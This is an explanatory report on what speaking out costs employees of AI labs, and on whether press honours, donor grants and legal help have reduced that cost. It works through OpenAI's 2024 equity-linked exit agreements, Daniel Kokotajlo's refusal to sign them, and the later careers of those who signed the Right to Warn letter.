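# Whether public recognition and donor support have lowered the cost of dissent at AI labs

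## What speaking out costs an AI lab employee

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2024, some of their current and former employees have criticised them, either internally or in public, often over how they handle the risks of AI. Several of these critics later received press honours, offers of money, backing for new organisations or legal help. Whether that support has made it easier for others to speak out depends on what they stand to lose. For most lab staff, the largest potential loss is equity, meaning shares in the employer or promises of shares.

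A dissenter is any current or former employee who criticises their lab's conduct. In law, a whistleblower is someone who discloses wrongdoing or danger, so many dissenters do not qualify. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that the most important existing protection for people at the leading AI companies, a California statute, covered only disclosures about violations of law. An engineer who thought a lab had tested a model carelessly, but could not name a law it had broken, had no clear claim to protection.

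### Pay, vesting and the size of the equity

Lab staff earn a salary, often a bonus, and equity. Salaries at OpenAI start above $200,000 for many roles, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The $1.5 million average is a Wall Street Journal figure for 2025, when the company had roughly 4,000 employees. Among large technology start-ups, Google came closest, at about a quarter of a million dollars per employee after inflation around the time it went public in the early 2000s. OpenAI has also made one-time bonus payments to research and engineering staff, in some cases several million dollars each, according to Calcalist.

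The $1.5 million is a mean, and very large grants to a few star researchers would raise it, so the typical engineer probably received less. Even a fraction of it would be far more than most employees could save from a year's salary. Someone who saved $50,000 a year from a $200,000 salary would need thirty years to match one average year of OpenAI stock.

Equity can also gain value after it is granted. A stock option lets its holder buy a share at a price fixed on the grant date. In mid-2026, that price averaged $2.89 for Anthropic's outstanding options, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Someone with 10,000 options at the average price therefore had a paper gain of about $800,000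 before tax. Hill.com, which tracks private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in equity at the listing, and about 3,400 of them held more than $10 million. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, which reports the estimate, cautions that these figures are the value of the shares, not cash received.

Employees do not own all of this equity on the day they join. It vests, becoming theirs in instalments as they stay. Technology companies usually start with a "cliff": an employee who leaves within the first twelve months gets nothing, and at the end of that year a quarter of the grant vests at once. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received options on this pattern in 2024, with the remaining three quarters vesting monthly over the next three years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic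 IPO*. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it in December, and that xAI had made a similar change that summer. The stated aim was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. For a dissenter, the change matters only in the first months of a job, because someone two years in still has years of instalments ahead.

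An employee who resigns in protest loses any unvested equity, which is equity the company has promised but the employee must stay until a set date to earn. The same is true of an employee who leaves for any other reason. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested and about $48 billion was still subject to conditions. Anthropic also grants restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over a share once certain conditions are met. Most of these required the holder to work for four years and the company to get its public listing under way, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains. Andrew Benson, who discussed the listing with CNN, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving.

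To turn vested equity in a private company into cash, the holder also has to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell shares to investors. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years and could sell no more than $30 million each. The rules of such a sale can favour those who stay. Fortune (2024), citing an unnamed source, reported that current employees would have priority over former ones in an OpenAI sale at the end of 2024 if holders offered more shares than the buyer wanted. So a person who has left a private lab may still depend on it for years before they can sell their vested shares.

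### Two kinds of agreement

Labs also ask staff to sign contracts that limit what they may say. A nondisclosure agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's confidential information, such as how it trains a model or what an internal test found. Such agreements are standard at many technology companies, and few people object to them in principle. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company at all, even based on public information. If a former employee writes that their old lab released a product too early and cites only published articles, the lab may have grounds for complaint under a non-disparagement agreement but not under a nondisclosure agreement.

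A careful employee can criticize a company without breaking a nondisclosure agreement, but a non-disparagement agreement bars the criticism itself. Either agreement can keep people quiet even if the company would lose in court. Bullock and Arnold thought that attempts to enforce broad terms against genuine whistleblowers might well fail under state common law or state whistleblower statutes, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still deter people. Someone who expects to win may reasonably stay silent to avoid two years of legal bills.

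### OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024

Until the spring of 2024, OpenAI combined the two kinds of agreement and tied them to former employees' vested equity. The arrangement became public on 17 May, a few days after the leaders of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, had resigned. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article for Vox, that the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff contained nondisclosure terms and a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach of it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

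Piper named one person, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left without signing. Most of those who received the papers signed them.

After the article appeared, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality".

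Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day in a post on X. Business Insider quoted him as writing, "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" but said he had not known about it. He also said the company had never used the provision and was already changing the paperwork.

Four days later, on 22 May, Vox published documents that former employees had leaked to it. They included the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed these papers, which contained clauses that let OpenAI take back vested equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that separation papers with the same threat bore the names of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then head of personnel, and that Brad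 Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement itself. The signatures do not prove that the executives read every clause, but they make it hard to treat the provision as a slip that nobody senior could have noticed.

The leaked papers also showed that OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign, too little time for many people to find a lawyer. One former employee did find one and refused the first version. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers. Because he could sell his units only through those offers, the new threat was nearly as serious as the old one. It was also consistent with Altman's claim that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening equity that had already vested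 was "egregious and unusual".

Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract at a meeting that same Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI sent former employees a memo saying it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the recipient had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms or the terms against soliciting its staff or customers, and to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit contract.

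When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, it made an exception for those whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. This is why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to a majority of past employees rather than all of them. OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell shares at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change. A year later, Bullock and Arnold noted that OpenAI's promise had not changed the law, so any other lab could still propose equally broad terms.

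OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity units, but the threat of losing them still discouraged people from speaking out, because they weighed what might happen to them against what they wanted to say. Any estimate of what dissent costs has to include such threats, adjusted for how likely the employee thinks they are to be carried out.

### The net cost as a sum

The net cost of dissent is what a person expects to lose by speaking out, less the support they expect to receive:

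net cost = equity lost + pay lost between jobs + lower pay afterwards + legal bills + (chance of career harm × size of that harm) − expected support

The equity term is mostly the unvested equity that an employee loses because they spoke out. Somebody who had already decided to leave next month loses almost none. For somebody who criticises the lab and hopes to stay, the expected loss is their unvested equity multiplied by the chance of dismissal. If the company can withhold vested equity, as OpenAI could before May 2024, the term also includes that equity multiplied by the chance that the company would withhold it.

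Pay lost between jobs is the salary an employee misses while looking for work. Lower pay afterwards is the gap between the old job and the likely next one, which for a safety researcher may be at a university or non-profit that offers no shares. Legal bills start with hiring a lawyer to read the exit papers and can grow to include defending a lawsuit. Career harm is less likely but more serious, and comes from retaliation that affects later job searches, such as a bad reference or employers quietly declining to interview someone with a reputation for talking. It has to be counted separately from the ordinary pay gap so that the total doesn't include the same money twice.

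Decent public figures exist only for the equity term. A prospective dissenter has to guess the other terms, and a cautious person will guess high. The sum also leaves out things that money does not measure well, such as losing friendships at work and the benefit of a clear conscience.

The support dissenters have received affects different parts of this sum. A press honour, such as a place on a magazine's list of influential people, can lower the chance of career harm, since a future employer who searches for the name finds praise as well as a dispute. It provides no income itself, but it may help the person raise money. It does little for dissenters unknown to the press.

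Donor money can in principle replace any lost salary or stock, but in practice how much it replaces depends on the size of the gift. A grant that pays a researcher's salary for two years covers the time between jobs and part of the drop in pay afterwards, but it is small compared with several million dollars of unvested shares. A new employer covers the same lost pay for longer. A rival lab may also replace some of the lost equity with its own shares, which a non-profit cannot do, though it may hesitate to hire someone who has just criticised their last employer.

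A non-profit's legal defence fund helps pay the legal bills of people who speak out, which also reduces some of their fear of those bills. It can also protect their equity indirectly. The departing OpenAI employee who hired a lawyer made the company change its threat, and if more departing employees had had lawyers, they might have challenged the terms sooner.

This support can affect a person's decision to speak out only if they can count on it beforehand. The sum therefore includes *expected* support, which is the amount of support multiplied by the person's estimate, on the day they speak, of the chance of getting it. An award that comes a year later makes up for some of the recipient's loss, but the recipient had already accepted the whole loss when they spoke. Any reduction in cost goes to later dissenters who see the award and expect something similar.

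Later dissenters may not get the support that earlier ones did. They may be less well known or have less striking stories, and donors who were generous to the first few people may have less for the tenth. Outsiders are also likely to overestimate the chance of finding backers, since the press covers the dissenters who found them and seldom hears of those who did not. Colleagues see what earlier dissenters lost, and their fear of the same treatment, the chilling effect, can outweigh the encouragement they take from the support. A fund that announces in advance what it will pay for, and for whom, avoids most of these problems, because even its first recipient knows roughly what to expect.

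### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented round numbers, a well-known researcher and an unknown engineer both resign from the same lab and criticise it in public. Neither had planned to leave, and both keep their vested equity. A backer who chose to help either of them would provide $2 million over the next four years. The researcher estimates a 75% chance of finding such a backer, and the engineer estimates a 5% chance.

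| Invented figures, in US dollars | Well-known researcher | Unknown engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity lost | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pay lost between jobs | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Lower pay over four years | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| Legal bills | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Career harm (chance × size) | 10% × 2,000,000 = 200,000 | 30% × 1,000,000 = 300,000 |
| Cost before support | 5,000,000 | 1,750,000 |
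| Expected support | 75% × 2,000,000 = 1,500,000 | 5% × 2,000,000 = 100,000 |
| Net cost | 3,500,000 | 1,650,000 |

Support reduces the researcher's cost by 30% and the engineer's by about 6%. The engineer's cost is still lower in dollars, but it can be much higher relative to savings. If the researcher has already sold $10 million of vested shares, dissent costs about a third of that amount, while an engineer with $300,000 would lose more than five times their savings.

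Seeing earlier dissenters receive help can lower the cost an employee expects from speaking out. Suppose, keeping the other figures the same, that before those cases the researcher would have put the chance of finding a backer at 10% and the engineer at 1%. Their net costs would then have been $4.8 million and $1.73 million, so the earlier cases saved the researcher $1.3 million and the engineer $80,000. A legal defence fund that promised to pay the full legal bill of any employee who asked would save the engineer $100,000, more than the earlier cases did, but would hardly affect the researcher's decision.

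Terms like those OpenAI withdrew would matter more than either form of help. If the researcher still held the $10 million in vested units and thought there was a 20% chance the lab would cancel them, that risk would add $2 million to the expected cost of speaking out, $500,000 more than the expected support. The share price matters as much. If it doubled and backers gave no more than before, the researcher's net cost would rise from $3.5 million to $7.5 million.

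The engineer could instead stay and raise the concern inside the company. If they think there is a one in five chance of being fired for it, with the same consequences as resigning in public, the expected cost before support falls from $1.75 million to $350,000.

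## Daniel Kokotajlo's forfeited equity and what followed

Daniel Kokotajlo, the only former employee Piper named as having refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. Soon after leaving, he described the size of the loss on a public web forum, where other users argued about whether donors should reimburse him.

### Why he left and what he refused

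Kokotajlo studied philosophy before joining OpenAI's governance division in 2022, where he worked on scenario planning, writing detailed accounts of how advanced AI might develop and what companies and governments would then face. He resigned in April 2024. He wrote in his profile on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety, that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is hypothetical AI that OpenAI describes as "generally smarter than humans". He told Piper that he had joined hoping OpenAI would act more responsibly as AGI came closer, and that he had gradually stopped trusting its leaders to do so.

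When Kokotajlo explained why he left, he criticised the company's judgement but did not mention any broken law, so the California statute that Bullock and Arnold discussed would probably not have protected him.

Kokotajlo would have had to accept OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism to keep his vested equity. He wrote in the LessWrong thread that he had refused because he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", and that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. He was giving up money for the option of speaking later, which is harder to value than a particular disclosure. He was also still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI, so he could call the company reckless but could not describe an unpublished test result to support the claim.

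### How much he expected to lose

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked Kokotajlo how much he had passed up. Kokotajlo replied that he did not know how to value the equity, but that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He clarified to another user that this was a share of their net worth with the equity included, so giving it up would leave the family with about $15 of every $100.

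A few months later, TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the equity at about $2 million. If both estimates are right, the family would have kept about $350,000, and the equity was worth five to six times as much as the rest of what they had. The estimates came from different people at different times, and neither rests on a published valuation of his holding in OpenAI, a private company then worth about $80 billion. Still, the proportion matters more than the dollar amount for judging how hard the choice was.

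One commenter in the thread thought Kokotajlo must be describing unvested equity, since technology companies usually offer only a modest severance payment for signing an exit agreement. The commenter later posted a correction after learning that OpenAI did tie vested equity to signing one.

Resigning cost him his unvested equity, and refusing to sign also put his vested equity at risk. The 85% and $2 million figures both describe what he stood to lose by refusing. Nobody has published the amount of his unvested equity. If his first grant vested over the usual four years, about half of it was still unvested when he left.

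### The proposal to repay him

A LessWrong user called simeon_c first proposed that donors cover the loss, apparently before Piper's article made OpenAI's terms widely known. He called the refusal a public service and asked whether funders of AI safety work could give Kokotajlo "some money or social reward", though he doubted that they would reimburse everything. He wanted both to reward Kokotajlo and to encourage other safety researchers to refuse similar agreements when they left.

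Habryka wrote that he might want to "create a precedent" and try to raise a substantial fraction of the sum. Repaying one person could lower the expected cost of leaving for others, as long as they believed they would get similar support. That benefit would shrink quickly if the next few leavers asked for money and got none.

Kokotajlo did not ask for money. He wrote in the thread that his family was doing fine and that people should not worry about them. He also said he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

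In the argument that followed, one user asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak would do more good than the extra wealth, supposing he would have given that money to good causes. The user thought the proposal could be worthwhile either way, because people in later cases might be less willing to make such a sacrifice, and their silence might do the public more harm.

Another participant said the refusal was clearly worth it, because anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety, especially in policy. A user called Buck strongly disagreed about nondisclosure agreements. He had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk at its office, and thought they were entirely standard. He was much more worried about non-disparagement agreements, especially secret ones. The other user conceded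 that agreements covering specific information seemed fine, but still thought the papers OpenAI gave departing staff were very restrictive.

This exchange is relevant to the incentives to refuse as well as the ethics of refusing. If AI safety organisations distrust people who have signed a ban on criticism, signing hurts those people's careers, and for somebody in Kokotajlo's position, avoiding that harm offsets some of the lost equity. He was likely to go into safety or policy work, where his independence would matter to employers and donors. An engineer who planned to join another lab would gain little from a reputation for refusing, and might even be hurt by it.

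Donors have difficulty finding out who has signed what. When an agreement is secret, as OpenAI's exit terms were, colleagues cannot tell how much a person is holding back. One participant suggested that people list the agreements they have signed on their LessWrong profiles and roughly describe their scope, and at least one person did so. Another replied that everyone has many duties of secrecy and that the written ones often matter least. Public lists would help only slightly for a fund that pays people who refuse to sign, because those people can already say that they refused, and anyone who signed secretly has no reason to apply.

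### The case for paying lawyers instead

After OpenAI's terms became public, another user proposed spending the money on a lawsuit. The user thought a court was unlikely to let OpenAI take vested equity from people who refused to sign, and that a ruling against the company could make every former employee more comfortable about speaking. The user expected partial repayment by donors to reassure them much less, and thought many might never hear of it. Repayment would also reward OpenAI for bad behaviour, the user argued, since the company would keep the cancelled equity while donors covered part of the employee's loss. The user admitted that a lawsuit would be expensive, but noted that the equity at stake was also worth a lot.

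Habryka agreed in part. He said he had not known how "shady" some of the contracts were when he first wrote about a precedent. He now thought a legal defence was a marginally better use of money, though he guessed that both were worth funding. Someone else then wrote that they and another person wanted to donate to either, and asked him to reply if an opportunity came up. Habryka said he would try to post one, but the thread ends without any such post.

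The argument for litigation is stronger than for repaying people individually when a contract term is probably unlawful, because one successful case helps everyone subject to that term, while repayment costs the full amount for each person. But litigation requires a plaintiff willing to take on a former employer, and a case can last for years while the person's savings are tied up. It also does nothing for losses that are legal. A donor could have paid Kokotajlo for the shares that had not vested when he resigned, but no court would have ordered OpenAI to do so.

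A good lawyer might have helped for much less than the cost of a lawsuit. The papers that OpenAI staff signed on joining required them to sign a "general release", which usually means a waiver of legal claims, within sixty days of leaving if they wanted to keep their units. OpenAI then gave leavers a much longer contract that included the ban on criticism. A leaver's own lawyer could have drafted a plain waiver and argued that it met the requirement. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it's uncertain whether it would have worked, but it would have cost a few thousand dollars in fees.

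Promising to protect people who break agreements with their employer could also affect hiring. Around the same time, another commentator suggested that donors guarantee the legal fees of former OpenAI safety staff who broke their agreements. A critic replied that this might make AI companies less willing to hire people who worry openly about catastrophic risk. Repaying lost equity raises the same concern. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, because labs also need safety researchers and a company that screened them out would have trouble explaining why.

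### Who restored the equity

OpenAI itself eventually removed the threat. When Altman apologised on 18 May, he invited former employees who had signed the old agreements to contact him if they were worried. A LessWrong user pointed out to Kokotajlo that the offer did not cover people who had refused to sign, and suggested that he contact Altman anyway. OpenAI's memo five days later did cover them, and Kokotajlo confirmed the same month that he had kept his vested equity.

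OpenAI had probably not yet taken anything from him. His sixty-day deadline for signing a release, counted from any date in April 2024, fell on 31 May or later, and the company gave way on 23 May. That fits Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It also explains why later accounts say Kokotajlo took a risk. Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* introduces him as having risked millions in equity, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast, describes him similarly. When he refused to sign, he believed he was forfeiting the equity, and for at least five weeks he had good reason to believe it.

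No public record shows that a donor paid him anything for the equity. After OpenAI's memo, he no longer had a loss of vested equity to make up, which may be why the fundraising idea went no further. So donors never set the precedent that simeon_c and Habryka wanted. Employees who study the case today can see that a company gave way to bad press, but they have no example of a donor replacing forfeited shares.

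He still needed a tender offer to sell the units he had kept. If he held them as OpenAI's price rose, they may now be worth much more than $2 million.

### Publicity, wanted and unwanted

In the same thread, Kokotajlo wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention". Another user told him they appreciated that he was not speaking loudly before he had something loud to say. Public recognition has drawbacks for someone who dreads publicity, since it brings interviews, hostile readers and the worry of accidentally revealing something confidential. An award would do little to encourage such an employee to dissent.

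Kokotajlo avoided the press only briefly. In June he helped organise an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. In August he was the named source for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article about departures from the company. He estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

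TIME published a profile of Kokotajlo on 5 September 2024, less than five months after he resigned, as part of its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. It wrote that he had made headlines by refusing the exit terms, and credited that choice with widening a debate about AI safety and corporate responsibility. TIME disclosed that it had a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, the company he had criticised. The website of National Whistleblower Day, an annual event in the United States, later carried his biography, which included the TIME listing.

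His reputation grew further in April 2025, when he and several co-authors released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years. About a million people visited its website, and The New York Times covered it. In May, Douthat (2025) interviewed him at length for a Times podcast episode, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, has had him back on its podcast to discuss a follow-up scenario.

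It is hard to tell how much of Kokotajlo's standing came from his dissent and how much from his other work. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and several of its predictions about chatbots and the cost of training models held up well. That record would probably have earned him an audience even if he had signed the exit papers.

### The AI Futures Project

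Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit founded in October 2024, about six months after he left OpenAI. It is based in Berkeley, California, and was first called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. It writes scenarios and forecasts and runs tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of the US president, Chinese leaders or the heads of AI companies. It had held about 35 of these exercises by the time it updated its fundraising appeal in 2025.

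That appeal, on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, listed five staff, including Kokotajlo as executive director. The group asked for $1.9 million to keep going until the end of 2026 if it made no new job offers, and up to $4.7 million if it made as many as five. In September 2025 the AI Futures Project (2025) announced that it had filled most of the funding gap, with $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and $3.05 million from private donors. The fund had also agreed to match the next $500,000 in donations.

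These sums add up to $4.49 million, close to the top of the range the group had requested. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, an entry in a database that collects grants from other sources, lists the fund's contribution as $1,535,000 plus the $500,000 in matching money. The $95,000 difference between this figure and the one used here barely affects the total.

The AI Futures Project has since grown to seven people. According to its website, its money comes primarily from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, with smaller gifts making up the rest. If either main donor stopped giving, Kokotajlo's job could be at risk in a way that a job at a large company is not.

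The appeal's low and high budgets differed by $2.8 million for five possible hires, or $560,000 each, which gives a rough idea of what such work costs. If the hires had started in mid-2025 and stayed until the end of 2026, that would be about $370,000 a year per person, including overheads. OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 was four times that, before salary.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who helps allocate grants on Manifund, made a token donation to the project partly because of Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower who had "tried to walk away from large amounts of money." He thought this reputation would help the team win attention from the public and policymakers. But most of his reasons concerned *AI 2027*, which he found "scarily plausible" even though he expected slower progress. Austin Chen, who approved the proposal for Manifund and also made a small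 donation, wrote about the team's talent and the scenario's polish, and did not mention Kokotajlo's equity.

Two small donors' comments don't show why others gave millions, but they fit the timing, because the large gifts became public five months after *AI 2027* and seventeen months after the resignation. The donors appear to have been paying for forecasts, and to have seen Kokotajlo's refusal as one of several reasons to trust him. The appeal described a donation as a bet on the team and its kind of work, not as compensation for what Kokotajlo had given up.

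### Which losses came back

Kokotajlo's losses returned to him at different speeds and from different people, and some probably did not return at all.

| What he stood to lose | Size | Who made it good | Time after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | About $2 million | OpenAI, by dropping its threat | About five weeks |
| Unvested equity | Not public | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
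| Salary | Not public | Donors to the AI Futures Project, at least in part | Six months to the founding of the non-profit, seventeen to the announcement of the large grants |
| Professional standing | No visible loss | TIME and other outlets, which raised it | Under five months |

The vested equity was the largest known loss. Reporting led to its recovery, and donors and journalists' awards played no part. OpenAI changed its terms only after Piper published them. Kokotajlo's refusal gave her a named person willing to forgo the money, although the documents that other former employees leaked probably did the company more damage.

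Donors took longer, and they gave their money to an organisation. A non-profit cannot legally pay its director more than reasonable compensation, so even $4.49 million in grants replaced only Kokotajlo's income. Paid directly to dissenters, the same amount would have covered a $2 million loss of vested equity for each of two people, with about $500,000 left over. The grants instead supported several researchers and gave Kokotajlo a platform from which to criticise the industry. Most donors who care about AI risk would probably rather fund a project like this than compensate individuals for their losses, which leaves a dissenter with no project less likely to receive their support.

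Kokotajlo also gave up any stock OpenAI would have granted him had he stayed. The 85% estimate excludes that stock, which may well be worth more than the widely publicized $2 million, given what the company paid on average in 2025.

Kokotajlo made his decision before any of this support existed. When he told the forum he was unsure whether it was worth it, he still believed the equity was gone, and no donor had promised to replace it. An OpenAI employee who resigned a month later would have faced a much smaller loss, because the company had withdrawn its threat to vested equity by then. Someone resigning from another lab with similar terms would still have had no example of a donor compensating anyone for lost shares.

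## What became of others who spoke out in 2024

Kokotajlo and twelve others signed the open letter he helped organise in June 2024. The others took the same public step but had different jobs and reputations, so their later careers are a useful check on his. Two more critics of OpenAI, Jan Leike and Leopold Aschenbrenner, left the company that spring, and neither name appears on the letter. Leike joined a rival lab and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund.

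### The letter and its four requests

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share this information with governments. It said that until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Some of its signatories also feared retaliation.

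They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
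3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise these concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request about confidential information goes furthest, but the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once their company had one. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that advises people inside AI companies, leaves these conditions out of its summary, which makes the request sound more like general permission to leak.

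The signatories asked for an end to punishments for dissent, not for money. Removing those punishments would help an unknown engineer as much as a famous researcher.

The signatories already had a lawyer when the letter came out, whereas most of the support that dissenters received in 2024 came after they had spoken. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after Piper's article and represented the group without charge. He said he would examine every legal option for protecting the former employees, including suing OpenAI. He had made no such promise to OpenAI staff outside the group.

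OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She pointed to a hotline, open since April, where staff could raise concerns anonymously. The signatories had wanted a process that would also reach regulators and an outside body. Google did not answer reporters' questions.

### Who withheld their names

Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. The split depends heavily on whether they still worked at a lab.

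| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1, at Google DeepMind | 4, all at OpenAI |
| Former employees | 6, five from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind | 2, both from OpenAI |

Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, and nobody still working at OpenAI signed openly. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had promised in a memo not to cancel vested equity, but removing that threat did not make its current staff willing to be identified. They could still lose their jobs and unvested equity. It is less clear why two former employees stayed anonymous. They may have doubted a promise that OpenAI could later withdraw, still been bound by a mutual non-disparagement clause, or disliked publicity, as Kokotajlo had.

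Accounts differ on the signatories' employers and number. The New York Post (2024) listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as their employers, whereas AIWI, like Bullock and Arnold, mentioned only OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The only connection to Anthropic was Neel Nanda, the signatory still at Google DeepMind, who had once worked at Anthropic. Post readers could easily have assumed that Anthropic's staff were protesting too. El Touny (2026), in *Whistleblowing as a Shield*, an article calling for stronger legal protection, gave the number of signatories as "eleven-thirteen" in one place and thirteen in another. The lower figure may come from the eleven signatories who had worked at OpenAI.

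Accounts also differ over who complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that July. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. El Touny attributed it to the group that wrote the letter, while AIWI attributed it only to whistleblowers from OpenAI. AIWI's description is safer because the two signatories from Google DeepMind had no obvious part in a complaint about OpenAI's contracts. The regulator has not disclosed any action.

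### The seven who signed by name

AIWI has also followed the later careers of the named signatories. The table combines its findings with more recent information from their employers.

| Signatory | Position at the time of the letter | Latest known position | Type of organisation | Public honour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Formerly OpenAI | Executive director, AI Futures Project | Non-profit | TIME's list of influential people in AI, 2024 |
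| Jacob Hilton | Formerly OpenAI | Researcher, Alignment Research Center | Non-profit | None known |
| William Saunders | Formerly OpenAI | Anthropic, after a period at METR | Another lab | None known |
| Daniel Ziegler | Formerly OpenAI | Anthropic, after Redwood Research and METR | Another lab | None known |
| Carroll Wainwright | Formerly OpenAI | Technical staff at an undisclosed organisation | Unknown | None known |
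| Ramana Kumar | Formerly Google DeepMind | Employer unknown; leads an open-source project | Unknown | None known |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind | Same lab | MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35, 2025 |

AIWI reports no retaliation against any of the seven after the letter. Five have a publicly known employer, and all five work on AI safety or forecasting. None is known to work at a university.

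Few of these positions look like rewards for signing. METR's staff profile *Daniel Ziegler* describes three years at OpenAI followed by two at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. He left OpenAI in 2021, so he had no salary or unvested equity there to lose when he signed. He then led research on AI agents at METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do, and later joined an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's own safety work.

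Nanda's promotion also came before the letter. Hindustan Times' *How Neel Nanda came to lead a Google DeepMind team* reports that he joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and took over his team a few months later, when its leader stepped down. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Innovators Under 35 honoured him for this research, according to its article *Neel Nanda* (2025). He still led the team in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

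Nanda is the only person who signed the letter by name while working at a lab, so his case is the most relevant to current employees. He kept his job, led the team for at least two more years and won an award. But the letter was a mild form of dissent for him. Its text named no company and revealed no confidential information, and the scandal behind it concerned OpenAI's contracts rather than Google's. His experience is weak evidence of what would happen to an employee who accused their own lab of hiding a test result.

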